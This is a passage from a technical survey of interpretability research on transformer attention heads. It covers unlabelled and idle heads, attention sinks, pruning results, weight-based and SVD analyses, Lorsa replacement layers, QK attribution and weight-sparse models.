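A convincing example would probably need an intervention as well as a readable pattern. Researchers could remove the proposed function from all the heads that share it, without changing the rest of each head's output, and check that only the predicted behaviour gets worse. The test that Bushnaq and colleagues ran on one pair of pieces comes close, although they measured attention rather than predictions. To meet their definition of superposition, they would also have to show that a group of heads carries more functions than it has heads, and so far they have worked out three behaviours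 in a layer with six heads.

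## Heads with no identified function

A head that looks meaningless by itself may be part of a computation spread over several heads, or it may have done little on the texts that researchers tested. The label "no known function" covers these and similar situations, and the tests that distinguish them range from a single ablation to experiments on many heads at once.

Most heads never get an informative label. The indirect-object circuit has named roles for 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and Makou and colleagues labeled most of the heads they classified in five Pythia models "sink" or "diffuse".

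### Five reasons a head may lack a label

| Situation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Idle on this input | Ablate the head on several kinds of text separately | The loss rises on some kinds and not on others |
| Idle on nearly all inputs | Measure the head's output and ablate it on a broad sample of text | The output is small and the loss hardly changes anywhere |
| Redundant with other heads | Ablate the head together with its likely substitutes | The joint damage is much larger than the separate damage |
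| Active but undescribed | Ablate the head, then try to predict which tokens suffer | The loss rises, but no known description predicts where |
| Meaningful only with other heads | Add up the outputs of several heads | The sum follows a simple rule that no single output follows |

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. A head that seems idle on a million tokens may respond to something that occurs once in ten million. Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup head looks exactly like a useless one as long as the heads it backs up are working. Whether a head counts as undescribed also depends on who has studied it. The unclassified attention rows of head 1.4, for instance, still had structure.

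### Why idle heads attend to the first token

An idle head still has to attend somewhere, because softmax makes its attention weights sum to one. Most heads solve this by attending to a position with a very small value vector, usually the first token. Suppose the first token gets a score of 6 and twenty other tokens get 0. The weight on the first token is then

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + 20\,e^{0}} = \frac{403.4}{423.4} \approx 0.95.$$

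If the first token's value vector has length 0.05 and the others have length 1, their weighted average has length at most $0.953 \times 0.05 + 0.047 \times 1 \approx 0.095$, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

The first token's score must be higher in longer texts to maintain the same share of attention. If 2,000 other tokens each have a score of 0, a score of 6 gives the first token only 17% of the attention, and reaching 95% requires a score of about 10.5.

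The first token is a convenient place for this because every later position can attend to it. In many models it is also always the same start-of-text marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short. Its keys still produce high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces part of the cause of GPT-2's attention sink to a constant that the model adds to every query and to a few extremely large numbers in the residual stream. Removing either the constant or the key weights that read those numbers weakened the sink considerably but did not eliminate it. The study leaves open why training favours a sink.

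Sinks are extremely common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. In Llama 3.1, these made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model, and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the 405-billion model. They also write in the introduction that "almost 80%" of all attention in the largest model goes to the first token on a typical prompt, but the figures in their table are shares of heads.

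### What sinks are for

The usual explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks can't be done without one. The proof uses a task in which each sequence has a start marker, one trigger token and many ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start marker. At every other position, it must output zero. In a single layer of softmax attention, the weight on the start marker at every non-trigger position must approach one as the error approaches zero.

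The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head puts 10% of its attention on ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. Their content is random, so the output can be zero every time only if the value matrix maps nearly all ordinary tokens to zero. But then the head can't output their average at the trigger. The result depends on softmax. If attention weights come from a function that can set them all to exactly zero, a model can solve the task with no attention on the start marker. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must use the sink at some position.

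Barbero and colleagues emphasise that attention sinks benefit the whole network. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. Heads that attend to a sink don't add to the mixing. In Google's Gemma 7B, the researchers changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. The change affected the other positions much more when they had removed the start marker.

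They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128 tokens at a time and became more common with longer texts, while validation losses stayed comparable. This result and the rise in sinks with model size in the Llama family both fit the mixing account. But a larger model with more specialised heads would probably also have more idle heads at any given token, so the trend with size fits both accounts. The two accounts are also compatible, since a head limits mixing by writing nothing.

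A third account differs on what the head writes. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied image-processing transformers and found two kinds of sinks with the same attention pattern. In a do-nothing sink, the value vector is less than a fifth of the usual length. In a broadcast sink, the value vector has a normal length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to the sink.

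Interventions confirmed the difference. Setting the sink's value vector to zero had little effect for do-nothing sinks but changed the model's final representations for broadcast sinks. Giving a do-nothing sink an ordinary value vector was disruptive. These models attend in both directions and read image patches, so the proportions may be quite different in language models.

This disagreement comes partly from differing definitions of a sink. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a token as a sink only if it receives far more attention than its limited contribution seems to justify. Fesser and colleagues define a sink by attention alone and leave its function to be tested. Makou and colleagues also use only attention to assign their "sink" label, and with their cut-off of 0.30, a head could be labelled a sink while directing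 most of its attention elsewhere.

### Letting a head switch itself off

If idle heads need sinks because their weights must sum to one, a head with another way to write nothing shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate after each head's attention. In the simplest version, the gate is one number per head and position,

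$$g_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i),$$

where $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the head's output by $g_i$, so a gate near zero switches the head off at that position.

Adding gates cut the first token's share of attention, averaged over layers, from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer the share fell from 83% to 4%. The models also improved. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the simple gate lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 6.03 to 5.79 while adding only 1.6 million parameters. Some of the improvement probably comes from the nonlinear step that the gate adds between $W_V$ and $W_O$, rather than from the reduction in sinks.

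In an ordinary model, strong attention to the first token is a hint that a head is idle. But a head in a gated model could have a readable attention pattern while its gate is almost closed, so researchers should examine the pattern and the gate together. Gating may not remove every kind of sink. In the image models, it eliminated the do-nothing sinks that Fesser and colleagues could detect but increased the number of broadcast sinks.

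### Heads that are idle on some inputs

Many idle heads are idle only on some inputs. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which is dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends to the first token, but has varied attention patterns on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero substantially raised the loss on the code. Someone who tested the head only on Wikipedia articles would have found no function.

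A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B has an even narrower condition. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Barbero and colleagues found that the start marker has the shortest value vector for this head and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head writes very little by default and a lot after an apostrophe.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of detecting idle heads in 14 models to estimate how many are idle at once. One used a head's average attention to the first token, and others used the length of its value vectors or of its output. For each input, they set the outputs of all heads beyond a chosen cut-off to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

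Accuracy stayed within 1% of the original with an average of 12.2% of the heads zeroed. The share ranged from 5.8% in one Qwen2.5 model to 20.6% in one version of OLMo-2. The selection of heads changed with each input, so this doesn't mean that 12% of the heads are permanently useless.

The best measure for most models was the average length of a head's output compared with the other heads in its layer. Attention to the first token did much worse, finding only 4.6% on average and no more than about 2% in the OLMo-2 models. Its results also depended heavily on the test. In one OLMo-2 model, it placed most of the supposedly idle heads in late layers on MMLU but many in early layers on a test of physical common sense. The output measure placed them in similar layers on both tests.

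Measuring attention to the first token can identify inactive heads, but it misses a head that spreads its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors. It can also flag a head whose remaining attention matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads met Barbero and colleagues' strict definition of a sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only 8.6% of the model's heads before accuracy fell by more than 1% when they selected heads by first-token attention, or 17.1% when they selected them by the length of their output vectors. The two groups used different prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many sink heads still do something useful.

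### Pruning from 2019 to 2026

The idea that most heads are dispensable comes from two studies in 2019. Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads from BERT, an early language model with 144 heads, and found that most contributed little to the tasks they tried. Voita and colleagues trained models with a penalty for each head kept, to make them rely on as few as possible, and summed up the result in their title, "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned". Kadem and Zheng describe the combined finding as a mixture of specialisation and redundancy, in which most heads could be removed without catastrophic damage.

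Recent models seem to have a smaller share of heads that can be removed, although the comparison is rough. The 2019 studies used much smaller models on particular tasks, and Voita and colleagues let the model adapt as they removed heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues allowed no adaptation and accepted a performance drop of only 1%.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads permanently, starting with those that attend most to the first token. Removing any one of these had almost no effect on MMLU. The table gives the scores before and after they removed many at once, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and HumanEval contains short programming problems. Both require the model to write out a solution.

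| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.597 → 0.594 | 0.392 → 0.263 | 0.348 → 0.341 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.701 → 0.690 | 0.861 → 0.317 | 0.750 → 0.543 |

Removing heads from Qwen3-4B reduced its number of correct answers on GSM8K by almost two thirds, even though the same heads seemed to contribute little on MMLU. Larger cuts lowered MMLU scores too. At a removal ratio of 25%, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.653 to 0.524.

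### Why a removable head may still have a function

Sok and colleagues selected heads by their attention on MMLU questions, so it isn't surprising that MMLU scores fell the least. A head that is idle on exam questions may be active when the model writes out a calculation, as the head in Llama 2-7B is active on code.

Multiple-choice accuracy is also a coarse measure. It changes only when a different option scores highest, so a model can become much less certain without its accuracy falling. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B by 25%, its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

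Averaging the loss over all tokens almost completely hides rare functions. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000 and does nothing on the rest. Ablating it would raise the average loss by 0.0002 nats, which few experiments could distinguish from noise. Its function would still be easy to demonstrate on the tokens it affects, although self-repair can hide a function even on those tokens.

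A slight general weakening of the model could explain the whole drop on GSM8K, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that the removed heads do arithmetic. Long answers give small errors many chances to matter. If pruning added a 0.5% risk of an answer-ruining error at each token, an otherwise correct solution of 200 tokens would stay correct with probability $0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$, which is close to the share of its score that Qwen3-4B kept. To find out what the heads do, one would have to ablate them at particular steps of a solution.

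### Reading functions from the weights

Any method that runs a model on text can miss what a head does if the text never includes what triggers it. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this with MAPS, a method that uses only the model's weights. For each head and every pair of tokens $s$ and $t$ in the vocabulary, MAPS computes the score $u_t^\top W_{OV}\, e_s$ that McDougall and colleagues used for head 10.7, except that $e_s$ is the vector for token $s$ as it enters the model. A high score means that if the head attends to $s$, it makes $t$ more likely.

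One use of these scores is to look for heads that perform a known operation, which Elhelo and Geva did for 20 operations in six models. For country to capital, a head qualifies if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the right capital is among the ten tokens that the head most promotes for the country (25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). They then tested the results by ablation. In Pythia-12B, removing the heads that ranked highest for capitals lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% but hardly changed accuracy on control tasks. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%.

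MAPS can also describe a head without an operation chosen in advance. It finds the 30 tokens that the head's OV circuit amplifies most and lists the five tokens the circuit promotes for each. GPT-4o then describes any pattern in the list or reports that there is none. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. Some heads capitalise words, some complete word fragments, and some go from a unit of time to a larger one, such as from "day" to "month".

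The 62% figure is one of the broadest estimates of how many heads have a describable role, but its criterion is easy to meet. Thirty tokens are less than 0.1% of either model's vocabulary, and a pattern among them does not show when the head attends to such tokens. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. The survey of GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders, which required a single theme, found one for only 14 of 144 heads.

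MAPS also misses some heads that do have a role. It can express an operation only as a relation between single tokens, so it can't capture operations that depend on position or longer phrases. GPT-4o described 60 to 96% of the heads in each of the middle and upper layers, but only 20 to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads write information for later layers in directions that don't correspond to output tokens. A head that passes on the identity of the previous token could easily appear to have no pattern under MAPS.

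Context can also change what a head does. For most operations, a head's score from the weights agreed well with its output on real prompts. But for the operation of giving a word's last letter, the correlation between the two in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.67 when the head attended only to the word and 0.36 when it could attend to the rest of the prompt.

### Comparing a head with its own average

Another way to sort unlabelled heads is to ask how much each one depends on context. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, first run a model on a large body of text. For each head, they record the average attention $\bar{A}_{st}$ from token $s$ to token $t$ when both are present, and the average value vector $\mu_t$ that $t$ supplies, already multiplied by $W_O$. For a new text, their prediction of the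 head's output at a token $s$ is

$$\hat{z} = \sum_t \frac{\bar{A}_{st}}{\sum_{t'} \bar{A}_{st'}}\, \mu_t,$$

with both sums running over the different tokens in the text so far. If "was" gives "October" an average of 0.30 and "cold" an average of 0.10, and we ignore all other tokens, the predicted weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the words makes no difference (repeated tokens need a small correction). The head's deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between its real output and this prediction.

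Such averages predict other averages well. One version of the method predicts the average representation of each common token at every layer, using only the model's input vectors, weights and recorded attention. The predictions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 with the real averages in GPT-2 and 0.82 in Qwen3-14B.

Predicting a head's output on individual texts is a stricter test. Adler and colleagues replaced the output of every head in three Pythia models with its predicted value, at positions holding one of the 1,000 most common tokens. Early in training, this hardly changed the loss. From about step 128 of 143,000, the replacement raised the loss, and the increase grew until the end of training. The finished models therefore need the context-dependent part of their attention, even if some of their heads stay close to their averages.

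In a ranking of GPT-2's heads by deviation on ordinary text, heads already known for in-context learning clustered near the top. Heads that track positions or the content of a passage also ranked highly, and the ranking led to descriptions of some heads that earlier studies had not documented. A high deviation is therefore a useful sign that an unlabelled head is worth studying.

A head that always supplies the typical information about each token could be very predictable, and so have a low deviation, but still be important. Deviation can also overstate a head's importance because cosine similarity ignores length, so a head that writes a tiny vector in an unpredictable direction would score highly. Combining deviation with the length of the output, which worked best for finding idle heads, would avoid overstating the importance of such heads.

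### Labels go to the heads that are easiest to find

Researchers usually label heads by choosing a task and looking for the heads that affect it most, so the published labels depend on the tasks they chose. When Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to GPT-2 small, it recovered the name movers and negative name movers from the indirect-object circuit. It also found 25 other heads that perform similar operations but had no such label. In GPT-2 medium, it added 46 heads to those known from earlier work. Some of these heads may be inactive on the sentences used in the original studies.

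A new task can expose heads that no earlier study had described. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models addition examples in which every answer is one too high, such as "2+2=5". In Gemma-2 9B, they found six heads that carry the extra "+1" from the examples to the new problem. When they replaced the outputs of these heads with those from ordinary addition, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to zero, and the model went back to giving correct sums. In Llama 2-7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31, and none of them is among the function-vector heads that earlier research had found before layer 20.

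The cut-off for including a head can also exclude heads that contribute to a function. Ye and colleagues first kept only heads that accounted for more than 2% of the effect. They later examined three with effects between 1 and 2% and found that these also contribute to the "+1". To see what each head contributes, they added its output to a prompt where the model should repeat a digit $x$. One head raised the logit of $x+1$, another lowered the logit of $x-1$, a third raised the logits of all digits above $x$, and a fourth lowered the logit of $x$. The two heads that lower the logits of $x-1$ and $x$ were below the original cut-off. Only the combined output of all nine heads amounts to adding one. A researcher who found only the head that lowers the logit of $x-1$ would have had little reason to connect it with addition.

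Researchers are therefore more likely to label heads that have a large individual effect on a task with a short answer and that write directly towards output tokens. Early heads are less likely to meet the last condition, but models depend heavily on early layers. When Sok and colleagues removed four layers near the start of Gemma-3-4B (sparing the very first), perplexity rose from about 10 to more than 50,000. Removing four near the end (sparing the very last) raised it only to 46. Removing early layers also did more damage in the other three models, though the gap was much smaller in Qwen3-4B. The removed layers contained MLPs as well as attention heads, so the heads may account for only part of the difference. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that early heads lack labels because they do little.

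## Units proposed to replace the head

Some heads have no label because nobody has tested them on the right text, but others may have none because the head is the wrong unit to label. If one head can do several jobs and one job can need several heads, a better unit would sometimes be smaller than a head and sometimes span several heads. Researchers have looked for such units by splitting a trained model's weights, training a substitute for an attention layer, and rewriting attention scores in terms of features. Some have instead trained new models with simpler parts.

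### Splitting a head into ranked directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) uses the least compute of these methods and needs no training. A head's QK circuit in GPT-2 small is a sum of up to 64 pairs of directions, and many different sets of pairs add up to the same matrix. SVD gives a set in which the directions for the current position are all perpendicular to each other, as are those for the earlier position. It also ranks the pairs by strength, called the singular value. SVD splits the OV circuit in the same way, except that each pair has one direction that the head reads and one that it writes.

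Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used SVD to look for the parts of GPT-2 small that matter on a given task. They gave every direction in every head and MLP layer a mask value $m_r$ between 0 and 1. In a QK circuit, a mask of 0 removes the direction. Elsewhere, it makes the direction read from an altered prompt instead of the real one. They then trained the masks to minimise

$$\text{KL}\left(p \,\|\, p_m\right) + \lambda \sum_r m_r,$$

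where $p$ is the original model's prediction and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The first term keeps the predictions similar, and the second pushes masks towards zero.

On indirect-object sentences, the mask kept about 9% of the directions. The masked model matched the original's answer 77% of the time, and its accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the original. On a task where the answer must be larger than a number in the prompt, the mask kept about 5%, but the answers matched only 33% of the time, so those directions are a poor stand-in for the model. The selected directions also reproduced the predictions better than the directions with the largest singular values, so the strongest direction in a head is not always the most important one for a task.

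Ahmad, Joshi and Modi then examined head 9.6, one of the three name movers. Its first direction gives a far higher value to the first token of a text than to any other. Direction 7 separates names from actions. In one sentence, "Jerry" scored +2.87 and "Mary" +2.78, while "went" scored −4.33 and "gave" −4.17. Direction 28 also responds to names, more strongly at the first mention ("Kevin" scored 5.22, then 2.07).

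The researchers conclude that the head runs several independent computations. This conclusion may be too strong, because a head that moves names has to find names, and the first-token direction could belong to an attention sink. The three directions look more like steps of one job than the unrelated jobs of the line-width head. The descriptions also come from the values tokens receive on the task's own sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes.

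### Why singular directions might mean something

SVD uses no information about language, so it isn't obvious why its directions should match anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a toy model where they could observe the features directly. The model represented 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its single head had to attend whenever one particular feature was at the current position and another was at the earlier one. After training, $W_{QK}$ had only one large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value matched the two features.

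The result also held with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect. Singular directions are perpendicular to one another, so they could match the relevant features only if those features were nearly perpendicular too. The features had moved apart during training until they were. Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions. They also predict that in real models a few singular directions should account for most of a head's score on a given pair of tokens, and GPT-2 and Pythia fit this prediction.

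In the 20-pair experiment, each pair had a different target strength, and this makes the problem easier for SVD. Suppose instead that a head matches "Mary" with "Mary" and "John" with "John" equally strongly, and that the names have perpendicular directions $m$ and $j$ of length one. Then

$$mm^\top + jj^\top = pp^\top + nn^\top, \qquad p = \frac{m+j}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad n = \frac{m-j}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

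Both sums are valid decompositions, so SVD could return $p$ and $n$. A researcher would then report one direction for "Mary or John" and another for "Mary rather than John", and might never notice that the head matches names. This ambiguity is probably worst in heads that match or copy, because they treat thousands of tokens almost alike.

### The Halloween head

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied automatic labelling to the top three query, key and value singular directions of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. A language model described the texts on which each direction is active. An F1 score then measured how well that description predicted which other texts activate the direction. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.143.

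Head 25 in layer 11 received two quite different sets of labels:

| Direction | Description | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Query 2 | cultural and religious festivals, especially Christmas | 0.96 |
| Key 2 | months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| Value 2 | Halloween and pumpkin spice | 0.96 |
| Query 1 | "from" with the name of a place | 0.85 |
| Key 1 | "Inc", file extensions and abbreviated places | 0.67 |

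If a text mentions Halloween and later a pumpkin, the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Cho and colleagues suggest that this marks the pumpkin as a decoration rather than a vegetable. When they set the second singular value of the QK circuit to zero, this attention weakened. The first pair of directions seems to be about locations, so "Halloween head" would be an incomplete label.

The scores are limited evidence. Many singular directions scored zero, perhaps because they represent something more abstract than a topic. High scores don't prove much either, as Cho and colleagues warn, because automatic labelling also produces plausible descriptions of random directions. Removing the singular value provides better evidence, but only of an effect on attention, not on the model's predictions.

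Cho and colleagues want to stop naming new head types. They represent each head as a point in a continuous space, using its top query and key directions as coordinates. Heads that are close together tend to have similar attention patterns, but the correlation is weak.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

SVD works on one head at a time, so it can't combine the parts of a job that several heads share. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a method that replaces the whole attention layer with a newly trained one. The new layer has thousands of heads, only a few of which are active at any position.

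A Lorsa head computes its attention pattern $A^h$ in the usual way, with queries and keys as long as the original ones. Its value and output are much simpler, because it reads one direction $w_v^h$ and writes one direction $w_o^h$. Its activation at position $i$ is therefore a single number, and the layer adds up the $K$ heads with the largest activations:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \left(w_v^h \cdot x_j\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^h\, w_o^h.$$

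The new layer receives the same residual stream as the original, and training minimises the squared difference between their outputs.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of queries and keys | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original → Lorsa | 2.25 million → 18 million | 64 million → 512 million |

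Lorsa saves parameters by having each group of 64 or 128 heads share one set of queries and keys.

In a comparison of training settings, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. Its error was generally larger than that of a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, but its task is harder because it has to predict the layer's output from the input, while the autoencoder reads the output it has to reproduce.

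To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a unit from the examples that activated it most strongly, then predict its activations on other text. They compared Lorsa units with autoencoder features in 24 layer-by-layer tests on Pythia-160M. Lorsa did significantly better in six and significantly worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa's advantage is that each unit also has its own attention pattern.

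### What Lorsa heads do

Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known roles. One performs induction only for the word "you", and two of the original induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute to it almost equally. He and colleagues estimated how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. About half needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more, although their main text says only about 25% are spread over several heads. Since the Lorsa layer is an imperfect copy of the original, these shares describe how Lorsa divides the work, and the model may divide it differently.

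In Llama-3.1-8B, a group of Lorsa heads helps with arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, a second for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads identify the second number in the same way.

These smaller units can still change their behaviour with context. One arithmetic head is active in addition when the second number ends in 2. In subtraction it responds to whether the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication to a second number of exactly 2 or 12. The label "ends in 2" would be reasonable for this head but slightly wrong, in the same way as many labels for ordinary heads.

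Most Lorsa heads turned out to be inactive, which wastes most of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, a 2025 follow-up, describes a different starting point for training, with each group of new heads set up in the directions that one original head actually uses.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders for the MLP layers. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing model internals, calls the result a complete replacement model in *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. The replacement model covers Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. For each connection a Lorsa head makes, the site lists the pairs of features that contribute most to its attention.

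### Explaining a score by pairs of features

Listing pairs of features is the core of QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues developed for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It leaves the model's heads in place and explains each attention score in smaller units. Luger and colleagues used the same kind of sum for the rhyme head, with features $f_a$ and $g_b$ of strengths $s_a$ and $t_b$ at the two positions. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, and the full formula also allows for a constant $c$ and for the error $\varepsilon$, the part of the residual stream that the features fail to capture:

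$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} s_a t_b\, f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b \;+\; \text{terms containing } c \text{ or } \varepsilon.$$

Sorting the terms by size shows which ones do most to raise or lower the head's score for that position. The only new components to train are the autoencoders.

The method changed the explanation of how the model answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, the decisive features drew on broadly similar information from "banana", and the main difference was which heads carried it.

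In what the researchers call concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it. These heads turn the input they attend to into a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes". In what they call discordance heads, the signs are reversed, and the heads turn the input into a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

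To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only in the queries of these heads. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", a feature for numbers that go up in fives interacts with the "5", again with opposite signs in the two sets of heads.

"Concordance head" is also a role label, and Kamath and colleagues don't yet know what range of properties these heads can check. But they give the pairs of features that the label is based on, so other researchers can look for cases where those features are present and the head behaves differently.

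QK attribution explains attention scores, but attention weights depend on how those scores compare. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, they receive weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, yet a list of pairs for the first position would show the added 3 as a large contribution. The researchers can inspect every position for such effects, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

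A score also doesn't reveal whether the head's output had any influence. For that, Kamath and colleagues measure how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature $f$ at position $j$ and a feature $g$ at position $i$ one layer later. If the features have activations $a_f$ and $a_g$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$a_f\, a_g \left(g^\top W_{OV}^h\, f\right) A_{ij}^h.$$

The single head still doesn't work as a unit. Stopping the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally" required altering the queries or keys of roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen, which suggests that self-repair caused much of the difference.

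### Models trained to be sparse

All of these methods start from a model that nobody designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, gradually lowering how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each part can read from and write to only a few places.

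They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss, with every other part fixed at its average activation. The parts are much smaller than heads and include single neurons and single entries of a head's queries, keys or values, called channels. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

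One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first indicates a quotation mark of either kind, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the first number as a key and the second as a value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The entire circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

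Sparse training makes a head easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee that it has only one function. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, and 32 of these are not part of the circuit. Gao and colleagues also found that only some parts keep exactly the same meaning on general Python code.

A second circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends almost evenly to the whole text and averages a signal for opening brackets. A later head uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. Makou and colleagues would probably have labelled the first head "diffuse" based on their attention scores, although it counts the brackets.

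The explanation also predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Few role labels have led to such a specific prediction about when a model will fail.

### The cost of sparse training

For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe such models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think these models will probably never match the most capable ones. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail also took a researcher about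 a day of manual work, and they had chosen tasks that looked simple.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses single weights as the unit of analysis. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in two sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. The same weight can still take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each.

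Two methods avoid training a sparse model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention of an already trained model sparse and reports that the model performs about as well as before. This limits how many positions exchange information, but the weights stay dense. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. If the translation works, the sparse circuits also explain the dense model. Their results with bridges are preliminary.

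### How the units compare

The table adds the three kinds of unit from earlier sections: sparse autoencoder features, multi-token transcoder features and the pieces of a parameter decomposition.

| Unit | Can one unit span several heads? | Does it help explain where heads attend? | Is it exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular direction | no | partly | yes, if all directions are kept |
| Autoencoder feature | yes | no | no |
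| Multi-token transcoder feature | yes | no, it takes the patterns from the model | no |
| Piece of a parameter decomposition | yes | partly | nearly, if all pieces are kept |
| Lorsa head | yes | partly, but it learns new patterns | no |
| Pair of features (QK attribution) | no | yes for scores, less so for patterns | yes, with the error terms |
| Channel or weight in a sparse model | no | yes, on simple tasks | yes, for the sparse model itself |

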